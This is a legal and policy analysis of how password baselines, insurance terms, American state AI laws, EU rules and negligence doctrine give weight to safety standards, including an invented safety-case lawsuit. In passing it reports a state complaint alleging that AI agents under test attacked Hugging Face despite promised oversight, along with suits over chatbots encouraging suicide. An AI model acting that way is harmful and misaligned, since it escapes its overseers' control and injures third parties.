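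Microsoft explained that organizations under audit often care more about how many settings match the baseline than about security. A company with advanced protections that let passwords last 365 days would "get dinged in an audit unnecessarily" and might have to return to 60 days. Microsoft therefore recommended neither a new interval nor an end to expiry, so that companies could decide for themselves without contradicting its guidance. CDC took a similar approach in 2022 when it removed specific doses from its main opioid recommendations.

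Microsoft gave no figures on how often auditors had penalized better-protected companies, but it had good reason to know how auditors used its list. Removing a setting also has a drawback. One reader who objected to another deletion from the same baseline commented that auditors would ignore any setting left out, so an administrator could weaken it without anyone noticing.

Software can preserve a rule even without an auditor. According to Oracle's *PCI Compliance Password Requirements*, its NetSuite business software makes users who have permission to view unencrypted card numbers change their passwords at least every 90 days. If their company chooses 120 days, the software resets the interval to 90 for them. It does the same for users who can view unencrypted bank account numbers, although those are not card data.

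These private rules can also be evidence of custom in a negligence claim. If a thief used a three-year-old password, a customer could cite the card standard's 90-day rule, and the company could cite NIST's advice in response. The card standard can also count toward Ohio's data-security defense.

### How an insurer can enforce a precaution

An insurer can influence a customer's precautions by asking about them on the application form, then charging more or refusing to sell a policy because of the answers. It can also make a precaution a condition of the policy, so that a customer who abandons it may lose cover, or it can exclude a type of loss entirely.

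Cyber insurers give applicants a long questionnaire about their safeguards and charge lower premiums to those with better security, according to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI policy website.

After a loss, an insurer can often rescind the policy, which cancels it as though it had never existed, if the company gave a false answer that affected the insurer's decision. In *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022), Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to rescind an electronics manufacturer's cyber policy. The manufacturer had said in its application that it used multi-factor authentication. After a ransomware attack in May 2022, Travelers alleged that the company had used it only to protect its firewall, not its servers. The parties agreed to rescind the policy that August, so no judge ruled on whether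 the answer was false or how much it mattered.

An insurance application can set a stricter standard than negligence law. Suppose a company uses multi-factor authentication on 95 of its 100 servers and has a sensible plan for the other five. A jury might well find that it took reasonable care. But if the application asked whether the company used multi-factor authentication on every server and it answered yes, the insurer could try to rescind the policy. The dispute would depend on the wording of the question and the importance of the answer, not on what a prudent company would have done.

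Multi-factor authentication was still good practice, so the Travelers case is not an example of freezing. But an insurer could freeze old advice by continuing to ask whether employees change their passwords every 90 days. A company that followed NIST would have to answer no, and might pay a higher premium as a result. Insurers can also be ahead of official guidance, as Midland Insurance was on factory noise in the 1970s.

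### Insurance for AI in 2026

Large insurers have so far responded to AI mostly by limiting what they cover. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, which protect businesses against claims such as injury and property damage. Regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests, and the exclusions began to take effect in January 2026.

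The Insurance Services Office, a private body that drafts standard policy wording, has also introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to bodily injury, property damage, and other harms such as defamation. Roughly 82 percent of American property and casualty policies are based on the office's forms, but far fewer may exclude AI because each insurer decides whether to add the new wording. Some insurers, including Berkley, have gone further and introduced "absolute" AI exclusions in policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Courts have not yet settled how broadly the exclusions apply.

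An exclusion does not enforce any particular standard of care, because a company that tests its chatbot thoroughly loses the same cover as one that never tests it. The exclusion may still encourage caution, since the company has to pay for its own accidents, but it does not specify which precautions are adequate.

Other insurers sell separate AI policies. PYMNTS names Munich Re and four startups: Armilla, Corgi, Embroker and Mayflower Specialty. Maximum payouts range from $2 million to $50 million, and annual premiums range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. These figures do not show whether safer companies pay less, since premiums also depend on the customer's size and the amount of cover.

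The article on the OECD's website argues that insurers should require good AI risk management instead of excluding AI, and suggests several existing texts they could use, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. But it gives no example of an insurer that requires that framework, and PYMNTS mentions no framework or certificate that the new policies require.

NIST's framework would be difficult for an insurer to enforce because it leaves companies to choose their own measures and thresholds. A certificate would be easier to check, since an insurer could simply ask whether the applicant holds one. Companies can seek certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization, or AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from a startup that also works on insuring such agents. It would take evidence from application forms, policy terms or prices, not just the existence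 of these certificates, to show that insurers require them or reward companies that have them.

The OECD article supports its argument with the 2008 financial crisis, when insurers guaranteed complex mortgage investments that they could not properly assess. It concludes that insurers should have demanded more transparency. But the example also supports excluding AI from coverage, because an insurer that cannot assess a risk may do less harm by refusing to cover it.

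Insurers also have a limited stake in preventing catastrophes. Suppose an AI model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people, and a court would value the harm at $10 billion. Hand's formula would justify spending up to $10 million a year to remove that risk. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million would expect to lose only $50,000 a year, so it would have little financial reason to demand such expensive precautions.

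AI insurance may develop as cyber insurance did, with exclusions as only an early stage. About a decade ago, businesses successfully argued that ordinary policies covered cyberattacks because the policies did not exclude them. Insurers responded by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber policies, and that market has since matured. But insurers need claims to learn which AI precautions work, so they are more likely to develop detailed conditions for frequent, modest losses, such as a chatbot giving customers false information, than for the rare disasters that frontier developers' safety cases address.

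## What AI laws say about following standards

Legislatures were writing standards into AI laws while insurers were limiting their cover for AI. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois all had laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. These laws require developers to disclose how they use standards, and Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit. A Texas AI law gives a narrow defense to companies that follow a recognized framework. None of the four laws shields a developer from an injured person's negligence claim. The European Union gives official technical standards more weight, but mainly in a company's dealings with regulators.

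### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

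The law names no standard or edition, so the duty extends to new standards as they appear. Developers do not have to adopt any of them, and could presumably comply by explaining why they rejected one.

A developer must follow the framework it publishes or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promises to follow a standard that calls for outside testing of every new model, then releases a model without the test, it has broken the law, but a rival that never made the promise has not. This gives developers a reason to promise little. A developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

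Only the state's attorney general can recover these penalties. The law neither gives injured people a right to sue over a violation nor expressly denies them one, and it preserves their rights and remedies under existing law. They can still bring an ordinary negligence claim and offer the developer's framework as evidence. The legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing such frameworks "an industry best practice". A court would not have to accept that finding as proof of custom, but a plaintiff could cite it against a developer without a framework.

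New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten topics, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The Act preserves existing remedies but expressly creates no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue under the Act itself.

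New York also gave its Department of Financial Services power to make rules under the Act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggests that the department may try to lead on AI, as it has on cybersecurity. The department's rules can add reporting and publication requirements, but the Act does not clearly let it order particular safety measures.

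A clause denying a private right of action leaves open whether a violation can count as negligence per se in an ordinary negligence claim. American courts have disagreed about the effect of similar clauses in other statutes. Even if a court allowed the argument, the claimant would have to show that the violation caused the injury, which might be possible if a developer skipped a promised safety test but rarely if it failed to publish a document. A court could also decide that the legislature meant to prevent mass disasters, not an injury to a single user.

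### Federal guidance as a substitute

All three states let a developer meet some state duties by following federal guidance instead. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements for reporting safety incidents are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses this route complies with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones. Failing to meet them violates state law, so federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary would become binding on any developer that opted in.

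New York has the same arrangement, also limited to incident reporting. In Illinois, the designated federal text can replace all of the developer's duties under the state law, but only if it also requires outside audits comparable to the state's. Ordinary voluntary guidance would probably not qualify unless its issuer made audits a condition of taking part.

These clauses offer some protection against locking in an outdated standard. California and New York must revoke a designation if the federal text no longer meets the conditions, and Illinois must update the guidance on its website. For example, if a federal agency relaxed its reporting deadline from three days to three months, California could not keep accepting the agency's text. But the conditions don't require the federal text to be recent, and the laws don't specify whether designating one edition also covers the next.

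### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

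The audit tests whether the developer complies with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, including whether it follows its own framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe. A developer could therefore pass by faithfully following a weak framework, while one with an ambitious framework might have to report several deviations.

Auditors must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The first part of that phrase recalls the AICPA's standards for financial audits, but the law does not name anyone to write equivalent standards for AI safety or specify which edition to follow. The first few auditors will have to improvise, and other firms may copy their methods, which could become industry custom before any regulator has reviewed them.

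Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. An auditor with few technical staff will find it easier to confirm that a developer held a scheduled review than to judge whether the review was good, as with the card industry's password rule.

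Only the attorney general can seek penalties for skipping the audit, and the law creates no private right of action. A clean audit report would not protect the developer from a damages claim, though a jury might find it persuasive. A report of serious deviations could help the claimant. The law exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, but that does not make the developer's copy privileged in a lawsuit. The developer must keep its copy for as long as it deploys a model and five years afterward.

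### The narrow defense in Texas

Texas's 2025 AI law, HB 149, comes closest to rewarding compliance with a published framework. Both Fryc and Baker Botts' *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update* describe it as giving an affirmative defense to companies that comply with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The text in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) is much narrower. A company avoids liability if it discovers its own violation in one of four ways:

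- through feedback from someone who believes there is a violation
- through testing, including tests that simulate an attack
- through following a state agency's guidelines
- through an internal review, if the company also substantially complies with a recognized risk framework

Following a framework therefore matters only to a company that found the violation through internal review. If testing revealed the violation, the company has the defense whether or not it follows a framework. If the company first learned of the violation from the attorney general, following a framework would not give it the defense, but it would still have 60 days to fix the violation before the attorney general could sue.

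Texas's law names NIST's Generative AI Profile, which supplements NIST's main framework and, according to Baker Botts, contains more than 400 recommended actions. The law refers to the Profile's "most recent version", so a NIST revision would immediately change the conditions for the defense. Ohio's data security law gives businesses a year to adopt a revised framework, but Texas gives them no set period. Soon after a revision, a company could argue that it still "substantially complies", or it could rely on another recognized framework, though it is unclear whether that framework must also be the latest edition.

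The law also presumes that every company used reasonable care, whether or not it followed a framework, unless the state proves otherwise. That presumption may have little effect, because most of the law's prohibitions concern deliberate conduct. For example, the law prohibits companies from building an AI system that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, but that prohibition would not normally cover a company that carelessly failed to prevent its chatbot from doing so.

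Both the presumption and the defense are in the section on the attorney general's suits for penalties. The defense expressly applies to "an action under this section", so it does not protect a company from an ordinary negligence claim. The law also provides no basis for a private right of action for violating it "or any other law". A developer might argue that this wording prevents claimants from treating a violation as negligence per se, but it does not abolish negligence claims that rest on other grounds.

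The four state laws compare as follows:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Texas HB 149 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of standards | Developer discloses its approach | Developer discloses its approach in detail | Disclosure and a yearly outside audit | Part of a narrow defense |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
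| Ordinary damages claims | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved | Not covered by the defense |
| Edition | None named | None named | None named | Most recent NIST profile, or another recognized framework |

### Colorado's repeal

Colorado passed a stronger law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. According to Fryc, companies that used these systems would have had to run a risk management program aligned with NIST's framework, ISO 42001 or a similar framework. Companies that followed one of these frameworks would also have had an affirmative defense against claims by the attorney general.

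Descriptions of Colorado's AI law conflict partly because many were written before the state repealed its 2024 act. Baker Botts listed that act as due to take effect in June 2026. On April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, as Scace reported in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. It will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

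Colorado's replacement law appears to give NIST and ISO standards no special legal role. Fryc found that a state working group had removed every mention of external standards from its proposal. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the legislature adopted the proposal almost word for word and dropped the duty of reasonable care, the risk management program and the affirmative defenses. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that companies no longer have an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

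The new act instead requires documentation, notices and consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions. It also voids contract terms that make someone else pay for a company's discriminatory use of such tools, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A claimant in an ordinary lawsuit could still offer NIST's framework as evidence of good practice, as in any other state.

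Colorado shows that a legislature can remove a standard from its law, at least before companies depend on it. No company ever used the 2024 defense, and none can now claim to have relied on it when deploying a system.

### Reasonable care and proposed liability shields

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but which never became law, would have required developers of the largest frontier models to take reasonable care to implement safeguards against catastrophic harm, and to consider industry best practices and guidance from NIST and other bodies. A court would have judged whether a developer had taken enough care by weighing the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, with no factor being conclusive.

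That approach was close to ordinary negligence law, except that the attorney general would have enforced the duty instead of injured people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025. SB 53 omits the duty, though the legislature found in it that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would instead have protected developers that complied with outside bodies' standards, even if no law required compliance. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) says such protection could encourage investment in safety, but warns that emphasizing procedure could produce "accountability theatre", with more paperwork and no real improvement. The legislature did not pass SB 813 that year, though it did pass SB 53.

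In 2026, Fryc found bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would offer protection from product liability suits. Developers would have to test and audit their systems "consistent with industry best practices" and send the attorney general a data sheet on intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and attack tests. Companies that only used the systems would need a risk management framework that incorporated outside standards. Under a Washington bill, companies that followed NIST's framework or ISO 42001 would be presumed to comply with the bill's requirements.

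A shield that depends on "best practices" may be uncertain, because if a chatbot harmed someone, the parties would first have to argue about which practices were best. They would call many of the same experts as in a negligence trial. Naming a framework in the law would make the outcome more predictable, but would increase the risk of rewarding compliance with an outdated text.

Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, would let a developer with a suitable safety protocol meet one of the bill's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or by making an agreement with a federal agency. Compliance with Illinois law could then depend on a provisional European code. SB 315, the frontier AI law that Illinois enacted in July, has no such clause and does not shield developers from damages claims.

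### Federal preemption

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws but had not displaced these by early December 2026. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state rules specific to AI, but the Senate removed it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with his policy. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws.

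Baker Botts stresses that the order cannot itself overturn a state law, because only Congress or a court can do that. In June 2026 Trump signed another order, which created a voluntary process for government review of new frontier models. Under the reasoning in *Fellner*, the mercury case, a voluntary process cannot preempt a negligence claim. A binding federal rule might preempt one if it deliberately gave developers a choice of safety methods, as the air bag rule in *Geier* did for car manufacturers.

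Blocking a state's AI statute would not necessarily block negligence lawsuits, because negligence law applies to everyone and does not depend on SB 53 or the RAISE Act. If a court struck down California's disclosure rules, a claimant would lose a useful source of evidence but could still argue that the developer had been careless.

### Standards and codes in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the most weight to harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a company follows one that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, then under Article 40 its AI system is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A record-keeping standard, for example, would help a company show that its records are adequate, but not that humans can properly supervise the system.

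The presumption usually applies to a specific edition of a standard. When the Commission lists a revised standard, it normally sets a date after which the old edition no longer gives the presumption. This gives companies time to adapt, as in Ohio, but the change takes effect through an official decision, not automatically when the standards body publishes a new text.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, rely heavily on these standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules, partly because the standards were not ready. EU bodies reached a political agreement to delay them in May 2026 (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

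The code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, has a weaker legal status than a harmonised standard. Articles 53 and 55 let developers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published", but following the code does not create a presumption of compliance. Developers that do not follow it must show the Commission that they have met their duties by other adequate means. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the developer made under the code.

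The code is therefore interim guidance in the strict sense, since the law specifies the kind of text that will replace it. The law sets no date for the replacement, just as the interim American auditing standards of 2003 had no deadline. The EU's AI Office must encourage reviews of the code as standards emerge, so it can update the text in the meantime.

The AI Act does not give injured people a right to damages, and meeting a harmonized standard does not settle a private dispute. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), crushed rock had swelled beneath a youth center in Dublin and damaged it. The EU's Court of Justice held that a presumption of construction products' fitness for use did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the rock was fit for sale. The presumption was meant to help products move freely between countries. A court could apply the same reasoning if a customer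 sued an AI company and the company relied on its conformity with a standard.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives breaches of safety law much more weight in damages claims. It applies to products, including software and AI systems, that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data without proving that the company was careless, but they must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm.

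Under Article 10, if a product broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the harm the claimant suffered, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. For example, if the law requires a medical AI system to let a doctor override its decisions, the presumption applies when a patient shows that the override did not work and that they suffered the kind of injury the requirement was meant to prevent. The rule resembles negligence per se, but the patient does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

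Breaking a voluntary code does not trigger this presumption. A claimant could argue that the same conduct also broke a duty in the AI Act, such as the duty to reduce systemic risks, but would have to persuade the court that this broad duty is a mandatory product safety requirement. Courts have not yet decided that question.

The Directive gives no matching presumption to companies that comply. They have a defense if a legal requirement caused the defect, but that would rarely cover a voluntary standard, since the company could have chosen another method. In most countries a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. Published guidance that warned of the danger would make that hard to prove. Releasing a better product does not by itself make an older one defective.

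### Whether these laws require safety cases

None of these laws expressly requires a safety case, but the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois require parts of one. Large developers must set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assess their models, consider whether their safeguards are adequate before release, and publish summaries of the results. They do not have to use this material to argue that a particular model is safe enough. A developer could report its test results accurately without explaining why they justified the release.

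The European code comes closest, though it remains voluntary. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining in detail why they consider the risks acceptable and what safety margins they have allowed. A good report would contain much of what Buhl and colleagues ask for in a safety case.

In the United States, New York could probably move toward such a requirement without passing another law. The Department of Financial Services may consider extra reporting and publication rules to improve safety and transparency, so it could ask developers to submit their reasoning for releasing a model. That would resemble the information-only stage that Buhl and colleagues propose. The department's claim to block a release over unconvincing reasoning would be weaker, because the RAISE Act does not require developers to get its approval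 first.

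## An interim AI safety case rule in a lawsuit

No court has yet had to compare a developer's conduct with an official method for writing AI safety cases. Most of the AI negligence suits now under way concern chatbots, but they raise questions that a claimant would have to answer before such a method mattered. A hypothetical case can then show how much the outcome depends on the method's legal weight.

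### The negligence suits of 2026

The leading ruling is still *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from May 2025. A mother alleged that her son became harmfully dependent on a role-playing chatbot before he killed himself. A federal judge in Florida dismissed one of her claims but let most of the case continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Fathom, an AI policy group, explains that the negligence claim survived because the mother alleged that the developers knew of the product's risks and released it anyway. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, as Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so no jury decided whether they had taken reasonable care.

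No court seems to have ruled in 2026 on whether an AI developer owed or breached a duty of care. The reported decisions concerned procedure. In February a California court coordinated twelve suits alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced users' delusions or encouraged suicide, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a murder-suicide while a similar case continued in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge doubted the state case would resolve every issue.

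Defendants in negligence cases seldom contest duty, but OpenAI has done so in suits over users' attacks on other people. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It made a similar argument on December 7, 2026, about a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, that killed eight people. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied having the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI added that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures would help OpenAI argue that it did not breach a duty, but a court that finds no duty does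 not have to consider them or any official text on safety.

Free speech is another possible obstacle. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, an article from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. If courts agree, most negligence claims over a chatbot's words would probably fail. The argument would be much weaker against a claim that an AI agent had damaged a computer system.

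Claimants already use developers' safety statements against them, though often to prove deception. In October eight state attorneys general accused OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes allegations about an unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research and about the age rating of OpenAI's app.

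California sued separately in November over an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts the attack with OpenAI's assurances that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint relies on unfair competition and nuisance law, but it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and foreseeability would also matter in a negligence claim. Four nonprofits sued five frontier developers for unfair competition the same month (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

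A developer's published framework could be more directly relevant to a claim of negligent undertaking, one of the claims in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Someone who voluntarily takes on a task to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly. A claimant could use the framework to show what the developer had undertaken to do. No court seems to have decided how much weight such a document deserves.

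### An invented case

The companies, the agency and the events in this case are invented. In 2027 a federal agency issues non-binding interim guidance that developers should write a safety case before they release an AI agent. An annex describes one acceptable method, running a standard set of tests. The agency promises a revision in 2029 but does not publish it until late 2030.

Three developers release agents that manage hospital records in March 2028:

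- Developer A runs the standard tests and bases its safety case on them.
- Developer B ignores the guidance and does little testing of any kind.
- Developer C decides that the standard tests are too easy. It tests its agent on copies of real hospital systems instead, and monitors the agent after release. It published this method in late 2027.

That autumn, each agent changes a drug record at a different hospital, and a patient at each hospital suffers an overdose. The patients sue, and their cases go to trial in 2031. The example assumes that each developer owed the patients a duty of care, that the standard tests would have caught B's fault, and that C's method would have caught A's.

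One more fact could change A's case. Suppose that in January 2028 A's engineers had warned in a memo that the standard tests missed dangerous errors, and had recommended C's method. The managers decided to wait for the agency's revision. The likely results, with and without that memo, are:

| Legal effect of the guidance | A, without the memo | A, with the memo | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | Probably wins | Probably loses | Probably loses | Probably wins |
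| Rebuttable presumption that a complying developer took care | Wins | Probably loses | Probably loses | Probably wins |
| Complete shield for a complying developer | Wins | Wins | Probably loses | Probably wins |
| Reliance until better knowledge | Wins | Probably loses | Loses | Wins |

If the guidance is only evidence, A can show that it followed recent official advice. A's patient can cite *The T.J. Hooper*, where one company's use of radios helped show that the rest of the trade was too slow to adopt them. The memo would probably decide the case, because it shows that A had reason to doubt the tests. B has no such advice to cite and must defend doing almost nothing. C should win if it can explain why its method was better, but its lawyers must first persuade jurors that departing from an official text was not careless.

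The presumption changes less than it appears to, because the patient already has to prove that A was careless. It matters most if the judge tells the jury about it, or if the law requires unusually strong evidence to overcome it. C does not benefit from the presumption unless the law extends it to equivalent methods. If the presumption were instead drafted like the one British prosecutors can use against a company that departs from an Approved Code, C would have to prove that its method was as good.

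Under a complete shield, A wins despite the memo. C still has to defend itself in an ordinary negligence trial, although its patients were safer.

The fourth rule comes from *Baker v Quantum*, which allowed an average employer to rely on the official noise code until better knowledge was generally available and the employer had been given time to act on it. A wins under this rule if there is no memo, but the memo makes A resemble Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, which understood the risk earlier than other employers. The courts gave those companies two years to act when they were already running factories. A had not yet released its agent and could have delayed the launch, so a court would have little reason to give it the same time.

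The agency's delay does not change any of these results, because in 2028 the guidance was a year old and its revision was not yet due. The 2030 text could help a patient show that a safer method had been feasible, as the later standard did in *Sappington*, but C's use of that method in 2028 would be better evidence.

The delay would matter if the injuries had happened in early 2030. An overdue text is weaker evidence of care and makes a presumption easier to rebut. The complete shield would still protect A. The reliance rule might also protect A, because the British courts let employers rely on the noise code even after a stricter draft appeared in 1982. That protection would depend on whether developers generally knew by 2030 that the standard tests were inadequate.

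### What the text does to a developer's incentives

Suppose the text's method costs a developer $2 million a year and leaves $15 million of expected harm to other people, while C's method costs $6 million and leaves $5 million. C's method costs $4 million more and prevents an additional $10 million of expected harm, so Hand's formula favors it.

The developer's own costs depend on the courts. Let *q* be the probability that a court excuses a developer because it followed the text, and *r* the probability that a court holds a developer liable because it departed from the text. If the developer pays in full whenever it is liable, then, in millions of dollars, it prefers the text's method when

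2 + 15(1 − q) < 6 + 5r.

This simplifies to q > (11 − 5r)/15. If courts blame a fifth of departures, *r* is 0.2, and the developer prefers the text's method once *q* exceeds two-thirds. At a *q* of 50 percent, the text's method would cost the developer $9.5 million and the better method $7 million. At 90 percent, the text's method would cost only $3.5 million, so the developer would choose it even though it is more dangerous.

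Protecting developers that depart from the text for good reasons would help only a little. If courts never blamed them, *r* would be zero, but the developer would still prefer the text once *q* exceeded about 73 percent. Under a complete shield, *q* is 1, and the text's method costs the developer $2 million while the better one costs at least $6 million. The developer would still choose the text's method even if the shield also covered the better one. To change that choice, the developer needs to face some liability for the harm the text's method fails to prevent, or the agency needs to update the text.

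In this example, if revising the text would lead the developer to switch to the better method, each year of delay costs society $6 million for that developer alone.

In practice, a developer may choose the better method to protect its reputation or win customers. It may also escape liability for reasons unrelated to the text, for example because the victim never sues, which would weaken its incentive to take any precautions.

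### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbors

Scholars disagree about whether courts should ask what a careful developer would have done. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence, with qualifications, because it is the only kind of accident liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law and because it can reach harms that product liability may miss. Examples include the theft of a model that its developer failed to secure and damage that a model causes while the developer is using it internally.

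His main objection to strict liability is that AI models can benefit people who never pay the developer. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $8 million and give other people $20 million in benefits. Releasing it with the better method would cost $6 million and leave $5 million of expected harm. Society would gain $17 million overall. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $11 million to earn $8 million, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, it would pay only the $6 million if the court agreed it had been careful.

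Supporters of strict liability can reply that the victims then bear the $5 million, and that a government could subsidize a useful model directly. That is reasonable in principle, but a legislature would have to identify the model's benefits and pay for them.

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argues for strict liability in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which Ramakrishnan cites. Under that rule, A, B and C in the invented case would all have to pay, however carefully they had worked and whatever the guidance recommended, so outdated guidance could no longer protect anyone. In the incentive example, the developer would compare the full $17 million with $11 million and choose the better method.

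That works only if the developer can pay the damages in full. Suppose the $15 million of expected harm comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $15 billion disaster, and the developer has $3 billion. Its expected payment is $3 million if it uses the text's method and $1 million if it uses the better method, which cuts the chance of disaster by two-thirds. Including the cost of the method itself, its total expected cost is $5 million with the text's method and $7 million with the better one, so it chooses the text's method even under strict liability.

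Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a developer risked an uninsurable disaster, with the extra amount based on the larger risk. This would let courts act before the disaster, but a jury would have to estimate the chance and size of an event that had not happened. The US Supreme Court has also limited punitive awards that far exceed compensatory damages.

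Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, prefers a safe harbor. In a 2025 proposal, he suggested that the government authorize private bodies to certify developers. Developers that joined would be protected from claims over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, where Ball is a fellow, sympathizes with jurors who must decide whether a company chose reasonable tests ten years earlier. It argues that experts should continually update standards of care, because a verdict years later may give companies little guidance on what to do now.

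Ball's protection would not cover the invented case, because the agents made the mistakes without any misuse. For the claims it did cover, the main danger is how a complete shield would affect incentives. Certification bodies could reduce that danger by updating their standards quickly, but they might compete for members by being lenient. The plan therefore depends on the government being willing to discipline a certification body even when its members are satisfied with it.

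Choi considered early AI standards too vague to define care. Ramakrishnan also lists him among the scholars who have suggested a professional standard, like the one for doctors. Under that standard, a court would ask what competent developers ordinarily did, and would tolerate some variety in their methods. A would probably win if most developers used the standard tests, and C might win as part of a respectable minority. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so they could set the standard for themselves. An interim text could also become the custom within a year or two, before anyone had much experience with it.

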